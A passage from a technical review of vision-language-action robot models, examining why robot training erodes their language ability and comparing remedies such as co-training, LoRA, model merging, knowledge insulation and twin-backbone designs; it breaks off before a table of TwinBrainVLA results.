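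The mismatch in the data has the most direct support of the three explanations, because it is the only one that researchers tested by changing the suspected cause while keeping the architecture fixed. Competition between tasks better explains why mixed training can hurt control than why robot-only training destroys language, since a model trained only on movement has no competing language task.

### Whether the knowledge survives

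Zhou and colleagues argue that the robot-only model had not really lost its knowledge. They call its condition spurious forgetting, a term from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025). On this account, performance depends on both knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task, and new training can break the alignment while leaving the knowledge in place.

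To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained a text-only model on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly which facts it had learned. The model first learned facts about 100,000 people and how to answer questions about them. When it then trained on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer, but it couldn't teach the birthdays and employers in the test half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150 and to 96% for the model at the end of training on the new people, so almost all the facts had been retained.

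Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism. In their simplified model, a vector represents the subject of each fact, and all of these vectors have a component in common, whose strength is $\alpha$. Training on new facts then changes the internal representation $h_a$ of an old fact at a rate of roughly

$$\dot{h}_a=-\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all of them shift together and the differences between them remain. But if the new answers are all of one kind, the shift makes the model favour that kind of answer for every question, and the old facts become unreachable.

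In a transformer trained on synthetic biographies, recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly and permanently declined. Subtracting the shift that the facts had in common removed the collapse. The slow decline came from smaller changes specific to each fact, and Palit and colleagues count only this decline as real loss. When the new answers were as varied as the old ones, recall declined steadily without a sudden collapse.

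Robot data seems likely to cause the sudden kind. All of OpenVLA's training answers come from the same 256 tokens, so training could easily push the model towards action tokens whatever the question. This would also fit the scores below chance. But neither of these two studies used robots or images, and a model can lose knowledge as well as its answer format.

The evidence from VLAs is less conclusive than the biography test. Zhou and colleagues say that templated reasoning "reactivated" question answering, but the model with reasoning was trained on those templates throughout, so it may never have lost the ability that the robot-only model lost. To show that the knowledge survived, they would have had to briefly retrain the robot-only model on unrelated questions.

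The finished ChatVLA model was trained on robot data with reasoning, then on a mixture of robot data and image-text pairs. It scored 37.4 on MMMU, near Qwen2-VL's 41.1, and a larger share of image-text data didn't raise the score. This suggests that the pairs mostly restored access to knowledge the model already had. Its 71.2 on TextVQA is weaker evidence for this, because the LLaVA data includes TextVQA material that could have taught the skill again.

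The remaining gap on MMMU came mainly from five fields: art theory, laboratory medicine, pharmacy, literature and psychology. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expert material in the LLaVA data. But if the model had kept its expert knowledge and lost only the general ability to answer questions, ordinary questions should have restored its access to that knowledge, as they did in the biography test. Either the model lost some of this knowledge, or it has to regain access to it one field at a time.

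Researchers could settle whether a robot-only VLA keeps its earlier knowledge by copying the biography test. They would retrain the VLA on a small set of questions about kitchens, then ask it about pharmacy, and do the same with a network that never learned any pharmacy. A large advantage for the VLA would show that the knowledge had survived. Researchers could also use linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity to see whether they can recover some fact. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) uses probes to study which physical properties of objects a VLA retains. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model could use it in a sentence. The blended model of Aissi and colleagues can't settle the question, because blending restores some of the original VLM's weights.

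### Forgetting earlier robot tasks

Robots can also forget movements. A robot that learns to fold a shirt may get worse at stacking blocks, and some recent work on this appears to contradict the results above. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes training π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 on LIBERO tasks one after another, while mixing in a stored sample of data from earlier tasks, a method called experience replay. When a fifth of the old data was stored, π0's success rate on earlier tasks rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while that of a small network without pretraining fell by 24.5 points in the same setup.

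This resistance depends on the replay. Without it, π0 lost about 70 points on one set of tasks and GR00T about 75. The lost skills came back quickly. π0 relearned a task in only 6% to 11% of the training steps it had first needed. This suggests spurious forgetting, but the evidence concerns movements rather than language.

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of π0.5 on real robot arms. Models trained separately on five single-arm tasks averaged 86.9 out of 100. A single model trained on the tasks in sequence averaged 31.4, or 97.2 with replay. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests make VLAs look more robust than they are, partly because the tasks in them resemble one another.

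Both results are compatible with a VLA that has kept all its earlier robot skills but now answers questions with gibberish, because the scores measure movement and the replayed data consists of robot demonstrations. Each new robot task also has the same format as the last, with images and an instruction as input and movements as output. Training on one task therefore helps maintain the model's ability to produce movements but gives it no practice at writing answers.

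Mixing in image-text data is the nearest equivalent of replay for conversation, but it seems to work less well than replaying robot demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues found that storing 2% of the old demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average, whereas Yu and colleagues saw general visual understanding decline even when half of the training data was general question answering. One likely reason is that a robot's stored demonstrations come from the same tasks researchers later test it on, while a set of image-text pairs covers only a small part of what a VLM learned from the web.

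## Training recipes that keep both abilities

Mixing image-text data into robot training changes how often a model practises each task. Builders can also change how much each kind of mistake counts, as the factor of 10 in *RoboQuest*'s recipe does. The general form is a weighted loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$$

where the two terms measure errors in text and in movement, and $\alpha$ is a number the builders choose. A larger $\alpha$ makes errors in movement change the weights more, relative to errors in text. The two errors have different units, so $\alpha=10$ doesn't mean that movement matters ten times as much as language.

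The data ratio determines how often each error comes up at all. If a fraction $r$ of the training examples are robot movements and the rest are image-text pairs, the average loss is

$$(1-r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+r\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$$

With $r=0.75$ and $\alpha=1$, movement has three times the weight of text. With $r=0.5$ and $\alpha=3$, the balance is the same, but the model trains on twice as many image-text pairs. A builder can correct the balance by changing $\alpha$, but only lowering $r$ gives the model more varied language examples.

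Physical Intelligence used both controls to train π0.5 (*π0.5*, 2025). It first trained the model for 280,000 steps with $\alpha=0$. The text term also covers FAST tokens, so the model still learned about movement during these steps. The data alone set the balance between language and movement. The company then added a randomly initialized action expert and trained for another 80,000 steps with $\alpha=10$, keeping web data in the mixture to preserve the model's language ability.

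RT-2 has no action expert, so it needs no $\alpha$. Brohan and colleagues adjusted only the ratio, by sampling robot examples more often. If builders block the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, as Driess and colleagues did, $\alpha$ no longer directly affects the weights that produce language.

### What image-text data adds

Co-training means training on robot data and ordinary image-text data in the same run. Brohan and colleagues compared it with training on robot data alone, starting from the same pretrained VLM. At 5 billion parameters, co-training made little difference to average success with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms (44% against 42%). At 55 billion, it raised success from 52% to 63%.

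Physical Intelligence trained a version of π0.5 without web data. The web data was image captions, question-answer pairs and pictures with labelled objects, including extra pictures of indoor scenes and household items. The company tested the robots in mock homes absent from the training data, running ten trials on each of four tasks, such as making a bed and putting dishes in the sink. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to overall performance. But the robot became significantly worse at picking up a named object of a kind that had never appeared in its robot data. It also became worse at choosing the next subtask.

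These experiments measured whether language data helps the robot act, but not whether the robot can still hold a conversation. *StarVLA* (2026), which describes an open code library for building VLAs, covers both in its summary of a study by Ye and colleagues that trained one kind of model with different mixtures of data. Co-training added data on spatial grounding, which means finding the object that a phrase describes. Further versions also used prompts about where objects are ("spatial guidance") and were trained on spatial tasks before robot training began.

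| Training | POPE (is the object there?) | TextVQA (reading text) | RefCOCO-g (finding objects) | Google Robot | WidowX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | not reported | not reported | near random | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| Co-training | 78.0 | 20.5 | 47.1 | 70.2 | 61.1 |
| Co-training with spatial guidance | 84.6 | 28.4 | 68.1 | 78.8 | 67.4 |
| The same, after spatial pretraining | 86.2 | 28.6 | 71.2 | 84.6 | 73.2 |

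The last two columns give success rates in simulated robot tests from SimplerEnv. In RefCOCO-g, the model has to draw a box around the object. An answer counts as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the reference box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Trained only on robot data, the model lost this ability within 20,000 steps.

Plain co-training improved control by 4.1 and 6.4 points. These gains are fairly modest, since SimplerEnv scores vary enough that StarVLA's developers ran their own evaluations five times. The full recipe gained more than 18 points on both robots, which is hard to attribute to chance. The language results are more mixed. The best version was good at telling whether an object was present, but its TextVQA score of 28.6 is low for a VLM. Qwen2-VL scored 79.7 in Zhou and colleagues' tests, although the test details may differ. The model seems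 to have kept the visual skills that it was trained on and that controlling a robot arm requires, but much less of the rest.

### Why co-training helped some robots and hurt others

Zhou and colleagues saw the opposite effect on control when image-text pairs made up a quarter of their training data. None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation has to rest on comparing models that differ in several ways.

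The simplest explanation is still that the models were trained on less robot data. StarVLA's code avoids this by processing a full batch of robot data and a separate batch of image-text data at every update, then adding the two losses, with an adjustable weight on the language loss. Each update uses as much robot data as it would without co-training, but takes more computation. If Ye and colleagues used this standard procedure, it would explain why their robots' performance did not drop.

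The choice of data probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues used random pairs from a general collection, while Ye and colleagues used examples about where objects are, which an arm needs to know before it can grasp them. A small amount of closely related text had a large effect on π0.5. Experts had talked the robot through household tasks step by step, and their instructions made up about 11% of the examples that taught π0.5 to choose subtasks on its mobile robots. Without them, the robot performed significantly worse. Subtask labels in the training data also helped a version of π0.5 that never wrote out a subtask while working. That version came second to the full model, ahead of versions that did write subtasks but had trained without web data or without the experts' instructions.

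Text that helps a robot act may not help it converse. Training on "pick up the plate" may improve the model's next movement without helping it explain a joke or answer a question about medicine. A builder who selects text only for its effect on control could end up with a robot that writes good subtasks but can do little else with language.

The share of image-text data explains less by itself, because Yu and colleagues' model lost more language ability than Zhou and colleagues' despite having a larger share. Model size is also a weak explanation. RT-2 gained far more from co-training at 55 billion parameters than at 5 billion, which fits the idea that a larger network has room for both tasks, but π0.5 benefited from web data with only about 3 billion parameters. The RT-2 comparison also covered only two sizes, and the two-point difference at the smaller size could easily be noise.

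The evidence that timing matters is better. Ye and colleagues' model scored about six points higher on each robot when it was trained on spatial tasks before robot training as well as during it. π0.5 was trained on language data throughout, and it had already learned about movement from tokens before an untrained action expert was added. ChatVLA, Zhou and colleagues' finished model, also avoided the conflict partly by learning robot control first and adding image-text pairs later.

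Finally, the benefit of web data depends on what the test requires. It didn't noticeably help π0.5 tidy a mock kitchen, but it did help when the model was asked for an unfamiliar object. When the objects and instructions are familiar, image-text data adds little and can reduce practice on robot examples. Reduced practice and poorly matched data could together explain most of the disagreement. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of robot examples fixed and replacing random image-text pairs with spatial ones.

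### Why π0.5 still answers badly

π0.5's web data included VQAv2 itself, so its score of 8.2 there in Aissi and colleagues' tests looks like a serious failure of co-training. Later fine-tuning on robot data may be to blame instead, as the tested version's good results on LIBERO suggest. Aissi and colleagues don't specify which version they used, but Physical Intelligence doesn't list LIBERO among π0.5's training data, and *StarVLA* lists π0.5's LIBERO results among those of models trained separately for each benchmark. The tested version had therefore most likely received extra training on LIBERO demonstrations. If so, its score shows that a short period of robot-only training can undo what co-training preserved. It tells us little about how well π0.5 could answer questions before that.

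*Actions as Language*, from Princeton University, tested π0.5-base, which, judging by its name, is the general version that users start from when they fine-tune. This model also did badly, scoring 21.7 on MMStar, slightly below chance, and 10.0 on TextVQA. It did much better on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, scoring 1,061.9 compared with 1,182.3 for Gemma-3-12B, an ordinary VLM four times its size. These results suggest that π0.5-base can still recognise a good deal in a picture but has trouble answering in the required form.

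The test may have put π0.5 at a disadvantage, because the model is designed for images from several cameras and the benchmarks supply only one. The researchers masked the other inputs. But they did the same for MolmoAct, another co-trained VLA, and it scored 57.5 on TextVQA, so masking alone probably doesn't explain π0.5's result. The researchers didn't test PaliGemma on the same benchmarks, so we can't tell how much π0.5-base had lost. Still, later fine-tuning is unlikely to be the only cause of π0.5's poor answers. Physical Intelligence could narrow down the cause by publishing question-answering scores from before and after it added the action expert.

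### Writing movements as text

With VLM2VLA, Princeton researchers tried to avoid co-training. They rewrote the robot data as text, to make it more like the data a VLM has already been trained on, and then adjusted Gemma-3-12B only slightly.

They started with BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. Gemini 2.5, a Google VLM, divided each recording into steps and described each step at three levels. For a recording with the instruction "open the silver pot", one step looks like this:

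| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Subtask | Grasp Lid Handle |
| Motion plan | Close gripper, minor downward adjustment |
| Action | 0.002, −0.007, −0.010, 0.0 |

The numbers mean the gripper moves 2 mm forward, 7 mm to the right and 10 mm down, and closes. The plan is in words, but the movement is a short list of numbers in ordinary digits. Gemma's training data included many such lists. Before any robot training, the model gave actions written this way much higher probabilities than the same actions written in rarely used tokens, as in OpenVLA. Labelling the whole dataset cost about $900.

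The recordings contained many tiny movements, so a model trained on them often predicted almost no movement, even when its plan was sensible. The researchers therefore combined neighbouring steps. In one example, ten small movements towards a yellow pepper became four, the largest of which lowered the gripper by 4.5 cm.

For the training itself, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves every original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

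$$W'=W+s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. In VLM2VLA, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. If $W$ is 4,000 × 4,000, it contains 16 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 2 × 4,000 × 16 = 128,000, or 0.8% as many. The correction can change the layer in at most 16 independent directions, which limits how much existing knowledge it can disturb. Training VLM2VLA took about 300 GPU-hours.

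The resulting model kept most of its language ability. The researchers trained a variant, VLM2VLA-AT, in the same way but replaced the digits in its actions with ten rarely used tokens.

| Model | MMMU | MMStar | TextVQA | ChartQA (reading charts) | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.0 | 46.3 | 68.9 | 55.1 | 50.6 |
| VLM2VLA | 42.7 | 48.0 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 43.3 |
| VLM2VLA-AT | 45.9 | 45.2 | 64.2 | 41.8 | 44.5 |
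| MolmoAct (co-trained) | 28.4 | 1.2 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 8.6 |

VLM2VLA-AT did about as well as VLM2VLA, apart from a drop in reading charts. This undercuts part of the original argument, because the variant should have lost much more of its language ability if writing movements in familiar text were what protected that ability. The researchers conclude that LoRA is mainly responsible for preserving it. But the two models differed only in the digits, and the variant still wrote its subtasks and plans in ordinary words, so the result doesn't show that LoRA would protect a model whose output consists entirely of action tokens.

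The familiar digits mattered more for control. The evaluation included more than 800 trials with a real arm in a toy kitchen, usually 30 per task. OpenVLA did best at picking up a carrot and putting it on a plate, tasks that resembled its training data, with VLM2VLA not far behind. VLM2VLA was clearly better when the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi. When asked for the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, VLM2VLA succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60%) and VLM2VLA-AT in 9 of 30 (30%). Both models still knew a lot, but the one with ordinary digits was better at using that knowledge to control the arm.

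The comparison with OpenVLA is less controlled because VLM2VLA has 12 billion parameters to OpenVLA's 7 billion and had help from a much larger model. After each movement, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared images from before and after and decided whether the robot should repeat the subtask or go on to the next. VLM2VLA's training data included examples of this judgement, but the model couldn't make it reliably. Its good benchmark scores therefore don't show that it could tell a person whether it had finished a task.

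VLM2VLA is also very slow. On an A100, a data-centre processor, it took a median of 6.1 seconds and a maximum of 48.8 seconds to write one plan and the movements that follow it, not including Gemini's check. π0 produces a chunk in 73 milliseconds, although on different hardware. In about a tenth of cases, VLM2VLA had to try again because its output was badly formatted. The researchers also left out rotation, so VLM2VLA can move its gripper in straight lines and open or close it, but can't turn it to pour or unscrew something.

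These restrictions may partly explain why light fine-tuning was enough. VLM2VLA learned its task with at most 16 directions of change per layer. Aissi and colleagues found that π0.5 could not control its arm when they cut its finished changes down to that many directions. The comparison is imperfect, because training within a limit can make the best use of the few directions available. Even so, fast and precise control may require broader changes to the network than writing a few coarse movements does.

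### Merging two finished models

The blend of PaliGemma and π0.5 that Aissi and colleagues made required no retraining of either model, but the method works only if both have the same backbone architecture. For each layer, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the change that robot training made into a sum of simple parts. The merged layer is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{VLM}}+\sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

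where $\theta_{\text{VLM}}$ stands for the VLM's weights in that layer. In part $k$ of the change, $v_k$ is a pattern in the layer's input and $u_k$ is the pattern that the change adds to the output when that input occurs. The symbol $\top$ means that $v_k$ is written as a row. The number $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of the change, and the parts run from strongest to weakest. The coefficient $\alpha_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that part to keep, and has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in the weighted loss. If every $\alpha_k$ is 0, the layer is the VLM's, and if every $\alpha_k$ is 1, it is the VLA's.

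Separate coefficients matter because useful and harmful changes occur in the same layer. For example, a layer might have one change of strength 3 that ruins language and another of strength 1 that helps the arm. Blending the two models equally halves both changes, leaving the harmful one at 1.5 and the useful one at 0.5. Coefficients of 0 and 1 remove the harmful change and keep the useful one in full.

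Aissi and colleagues froze both models and trained only the coefficients, about 380,000 of them. They used 5,000 camera images from LIBERO with captions written by PaliGemma, and 5,000 examples of the VLA's own movements. The loss rewarded accurate captions and movements, and penalised the merged model for departing from PaliGemma's word probabilities or the VLA's movement predictions. This took about three hours on one H100 processor.

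| Model | VQAv2 | Questions about the state of objects | LIBERO-Spatial | RoboCasa (open fridge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 44.4 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 88.0 | 71 |
| π0.5, merged | 48.7 | 32.3 | 89.3 | 65 |
| π0.5, one coefficient per layer | 38.2 | 43.4 | 6.2 | not reported |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 15.5 | 70.0 | 78 |
| π0-FAST, merged | 28.9 | 29.7 | 61.2 | 56 |

Merging left π0.5's success almost unchanged on LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot has to pick the right bowl by its location. Success rose from 88.0% to 89.3%, well within the variation between repeated runs (standard deviation 3.1 points). It fell slightly on the two other sets of LIBERO tasks and by four to nine points in RoboCasa, a harder simulation of varied kitchens. Merging also helped π0.5 regain most of its score on VQAv2, but it regained less on questions about robot scenes, which are closer to what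 a person would ask a robot at work.

The row with one coefficient per layer shows why the finer split was necessary, since that version recovered much of its language ability but could barely control the arm. In the successful version of π0.5, the learned coefficients were on average zero for the 200 strongest changes in each layer and rose to about 0.8 among the weaker ones. So the largest changes from robot training added little to movement beyond what the weaker ones provided, and removing them restored language ability.

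Merging worked less well for π0-FAST, which lost about nine points on LIBERO and recovered only about half of PaliGemma's score on VQAv2. Aissi and colleagues suggest this is because π0-FAST produces words and movements from the same output layer. π0.5 has a separate action expert, which merging leaves untouched.

Unlike co-training, merging can be done after a customer has adapted a robot to a new task, which is probably when this version of π0.5 lost some of its language ability. But merging can only restore abilities the original VLM had, and PaliGemma itself scored only moderately on VQAv2. The coefficients also came from LIBERO images, and all the robot tests were in simulation. Aissi and colleagues tested language with captions and single questions, but not with conversations of several turns or questions asked while the arm was moving.

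## Separate parts for speech and movement inside one network

Merging repairs a model after robot training has damaged its language ability. Builders can also try to prevent the damage by giving speech and movement some separate weights from the start. Separating them completely would waste much of what the VLM has learned, because a robot has to find a knife both to pick it up and to tell somebody where it is.

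VLMs are usually transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention lets a token's vector take in information from other tokens' vectors, such as the one for the image patch that shows the knife. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. ChatVLA has separate feed-forward parts for speech and movement but shares attention between them. Knowledge insulation, which Driess and colleagues developed after π0 failed to follow instructions, gives movement its own small network and prevents that network's errors from changing the backbone. TwinBrainVLA contains two full copies of a VLM, and training changes only one of them.

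### ChatVLA: shared attention, separate feed-forward layers

Zhou and colleagues built ChatVLA on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. If $x$ is a token's vector after the attention part of a layer, the layer's output is

$$x_{\text{out}}=x+\begin{cases}\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{text}}(x)&\text{in conversation}\\[2pt]\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{robot}}(x)&\text{in control}\end{cases}$$

where the two FFNs are feed-forward parts with different weights. The choice between them depends on the system prompt, a fixed line that comes before the user's input. "Answer based on question" selects the text path, and "Predict robot action" selects the robot path. Only one path runs at a time, so ChatVLA needs about as much computation per token as Qwen2-VL, although the computer has to store both sets of weights. ChatVLA can't answer a question and compute a movement in the same pass, and a person or another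 program has to pick the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues share the attention weights because both tasks require the model to recognise and locate objects. They say their experiments support sharing attention over separating it, but the paper doesn't report a comparison between the two.

ChatVLA first learns control, using only the robot path. A second training stage mixes image-text pairs with robot data at a 1:3 ratio and updates both paths. Zhou and colleagues chose this order because they consider control much harder to learn and expect a VLM that could already converse to need only a little retraining to recover that ability.

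The architecture limits how much the first phase, which uses only robot data, can harm language ability. The text path is inactive during this phase, so its feed-forward weights don't change, and feed-forward parts hold most of the weights in a typical transformer layer. If the text path starts as a copy of Qwen2-VL's weights, which seems likely, the second phase mainly has to adjust it to the attention weights that the first phase changed. ChatVLA's scores are therefore weaker evidence that knowledge survives robot training, since much of that knowledge may have been in weights that the first phase didn't change.

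| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL | ChatVLA | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (visual reasoning) | 48.0 | 47.2 | 98% |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 88.6 | 83.3 | 94% |
| MMMU (exam questions) | 41.1 | 37.4 | 91% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.9 | 57.0 | 91% |
| TextVQA (reading text in photos) | 79.7 | 71.2 | 89% |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 73.5 | 59.9 | 81% |
| MTVQA (text in several languages) | 18.1 | 11.5 | 64% |

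ChatVLA scored below Qwen2-VL on all 13 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues tried, usually by about a tenth. The loss was larger on ChartQA, possibly because none of the five datasets they list as sources of the image-text pairs is about charts. (The paper's text gives the MMStar score as 37.4, but that is the MMMU score.)

A small share of image-text data was enough to get these results. Zhou and colleagues also trained versions with image-text and robot data in ratios of 1:1 and 3:1, for the same number of steps. Going from the smallest share of image-text data to the largest lowered MMMU from 37.4 to 35.3 but raised TextVQA from 71.2 to 72.7 and ChartQA from 59.9 to 63.2. The smallest share did best on 7 of 12 benchmarks and the largest on the other 5, most of which involve reading text in images. They report only language scores for these versions, so we don't know whether more image-text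 data would have made the robot perform worse.

In the largest group of robot tests, ChatVLA succeeded in 55 of 107 trials, compared with 20 for OpenVLA and 18 for Octo, another open robot model. The 12 tasks included hanging up a cup and taking bread out of a refrigerator. A rough 95% confidence interval for a success rate $p$ over $n$ trials is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 51% for ChatVLA (interval 42% to 61%) and 19% for OpenVLA (interval 11% to 26%). The difference is about 33 percentage points, plus or minus 12, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The individual tasks had only 6 to 13 trials each and provide much weaker evidence. ChatVLA hung up the cup in 2 of 6 trials and OpenVLA in none, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

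However, the two models differ in almost everything, including their backbones and how they produce movements. Unlike OpenVLA, ChatVLA also trained on reasoning lines. Any of these differences could have produced the gap.

Zhou and colleagues designed the separate paths to fix the drop in robot success when they added image-text pairs to ordinary training. To show that the paths fixed it, they would need to train the same VLM on the same data with and without them and test both versions on the same tasks. The trials against OpenVLA show that ChatVLA can keep most of its language ability and still control a robot fairly well, but they can't show how much the architecture contributed.

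### Knowledge insulation: blocking the expert's errors

In ChatVLA, training on robot data still changes the attention weights that conversation depends on. Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence instead used the π0 design, which gives an action expert its own attention and feed-forward weights. They added a stop-gradient between the expert and the backbone.

A stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, passes a number forward unchanged but treats it as a constant in the derivatives used to update the weights. Suppose a backbone weight $w=2$ turns an input of 3 into 6, and an expert weight $v=0.5$ turns that 6 into 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 4. Its derivative is $2(3-5)\cdot6=-24$ for $v$ and $2(3-5)\cdot0.5\cdot3=-6$ for $w$, so ordinary training would increase both weights. With a stop-gradient on the 6, the expert still receives 6 and training still increases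 $v$, but the derivative for $w$ is treated as zero, so $w$ stays at 2.

The backbone and the expert interact only through attention, so that is where the stop-gradient goes. Attention gives each token a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query and another's key is a score for how much the first should take from the second. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the average of the values with those weights. If $b$ stands for the backbone's tokens and $a$ for the expert's, the weights are

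$$\begin{pmatrix}P_{bb}&0\\P_{ab}&P_{aa}\end{pmatrix}=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\begin{pmatrix}Q_bK_b^{\top}&0\\Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top}&Q_aK_a^{\top}\end{pmatrix}+A\right)$$

and the results are

$$E_b=P_{bb}V_b,\qquad E_a=P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b)+P_{aa}V_a$$

The matrix $A$ contains $-\infty$ wherever one token may not take information from another, which sets the corresponding attention weight to zero. The backbone's tokens therefore take information only from each other, while the expert's tokens take it from both groups. The backbone's keys affect how much weight the expert's tokens give to each backbone token, and its values affect what information they receive. Both need a stop-gradient because the expert's error could otherwise reach the backbone through either one.

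### Why the backbone still needs action tokens

With the stop-gradient alone, the backbone would learn nothing about movement. Driess and colleagues tested the extreme case by freezing the backbone and training only the expert. They report 0% performance, citing tests of putting items in a drawer and folding T-shirts. A small action head had also failed on a frozen VLM in the earlier study that compared VLM representations. The new result shows that an expert with 300 million weights doesn't solve the problem either. PaliGemma, the VLM inside the model, had never been trained on robot data, and its internal representation of a scene apparently leaves out information needed to control a robot arm.

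That is why Driess and colleagues also train the backbone on FAST tokens, which are used only during training. When the robot is working, the expert produces the movements, and the backbone doesn't have to write out action tokens. FAST tokens and the expert's tokens can't attend to each other, because both encode the same movement and the model could copy the answer from one to the other.

Driess and colleagues tested these choices by removing them one at a time. The robot had to open a drawer and put particular objects into it, in a kitchen that was not in its training data. Without the stop-gradient, it had trouble picking the objects it was told to. They also tried HybridVLA, a similar method in which the action tokens can attend to the expert's movement, and it did much worse.

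The stop-gradient made less difference in other conditions. When the robot cleared a table, the version without the stop-gradient also did well after training on data from a single type of robot, but it completed less of the task after training on data from many types. Removing image-text data hurt that version's ability to follow instructions, while the insulated model lost only a little of its task performance. Either the stop-gradient or image-text data seems to provide much of the protection, at least for following commands. Image-text data was especially important when the robot had to move unfamiliar objects into a drawer, presumably because blocking harmful changes doesn't teach a model what a new object looks like.

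FAST tokens were also better than binned ones as training targets for the backbone, although binned tokens were better than none. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach a similar level at clearing the table. Training with both kinds of output takes about 20% more computation. If that applies to each step, the insulated model needs about 16% (1.2/7.5) of π0's total computation.

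The real-robot comparisons used only ten trials per task for each model, so small differences between versions are weak evidence that one is better. In a separate set of tabletop tasks on a different robot, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09. On LIBERO's long tasks, the insulated model succeeded in 85.8% of trials, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Driess and colleagues say that it still ignores instructions at times, probably because the training data lets it infer the task from the scene.

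These results all concern following language instructions, and Driess and colleagues report no scores for answering questions. A stop-gradient can't protect conversation on its own, because it blocks only the gradients from the action expert. π0-FAST has no action expert, yet it lost most of its ability to answer questions, and the insulated backbone trains on the same kind of tokens. If the insulated backbone can still converse, that is probably largely because its training data includes captions and question-answer pairs.

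### Later robots that use insulation

In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) tested insulation and language training separately. They collected 1,718 hours of demonstrations on a two-armed robot, and people divided each recording into subtasks and described them in words. Starting from π0.5, the researchers built a model that writes its next subtask and then produces the movement. In versions with subtask training, 30% of each batch trained the model to write subtasks and the rest trained it to move.

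The table below shows averages over six tasks. The first score appears to credit partial progress, and the second appears to count only completed tasks.

| Training | Partial credit | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks and insulation | 72.6 | 28.0 |
| Subtasks only | 67.6 | 24.7 |
| Insulation only | 67.1 | 26.0 |
| Neither | 59.1 | 17.3 |

Insulation raised both averages whether or not the model trained on subtasks, and raised them more when it didn't. This fits Driess and colleagues' finding that language data and a stop-gradient partly substitute for each other. But among the models trained on subtasks, the one without insulation did better on a task with a towel, scoring 86.0 against 72.0 on the more lenient measure.

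The completion rates on individual tasks are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 trials per task and 150 per version. With that many trials, a 3.3-point difference in completed tasks could easily be chance, and even the 8.7-point gain without subtasks is borderline. The effect has the same direction in all four comparisons of the averages, so some benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

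Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabVLA*, used the method for simulated laboratory robots that pour liquids and press buttons on instruments. They first taught the backbone, Qwen3-VL-4B, about movement by training it on FAST tokens, and then attached the expert with a stop-gradient between the two. Driess and colleagues had trained the backbone and expert together. LabVLA had the highest average success of the models compared on LabUtopia, a benchmark of simulated laboratory tasks. It also had laboratory training data made for it, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of insulation.

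### TwinBrainVLA: a frozen copy beside a trainable one

If a frozen VLM can't control a robot and a trained one loses the ability to converse, a builder could use both. Yu and colleagues did this in TwinBrainVLA, which starts with two identical copies of a VLM, freezes one and trains the other only on robot data. An action expert then uses flow matching to generate movements from the trainable copy's output.

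The trainable copy can use what the frozen copy computes. In each layer, its tokens attend to the keys and values of both copies:

$$K=[K_{\text{frozen}};K_{\text{train}}],\qquad V=[V_{\text{frozen}};V_{\text{train}}]$$

$$\text{attention output}=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{\text{train}}K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The semicolon joins the two lists into one, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. The frozen copy attends only to itself, so the trainable copy's computations cannot affect it.

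Yu and colleagues tested TwinBrainVLA on four tasks in SimplerEnv, including putting a spoon on a towel and stacking blocks. They used two VLMs as starting points. The table gives average success rates.

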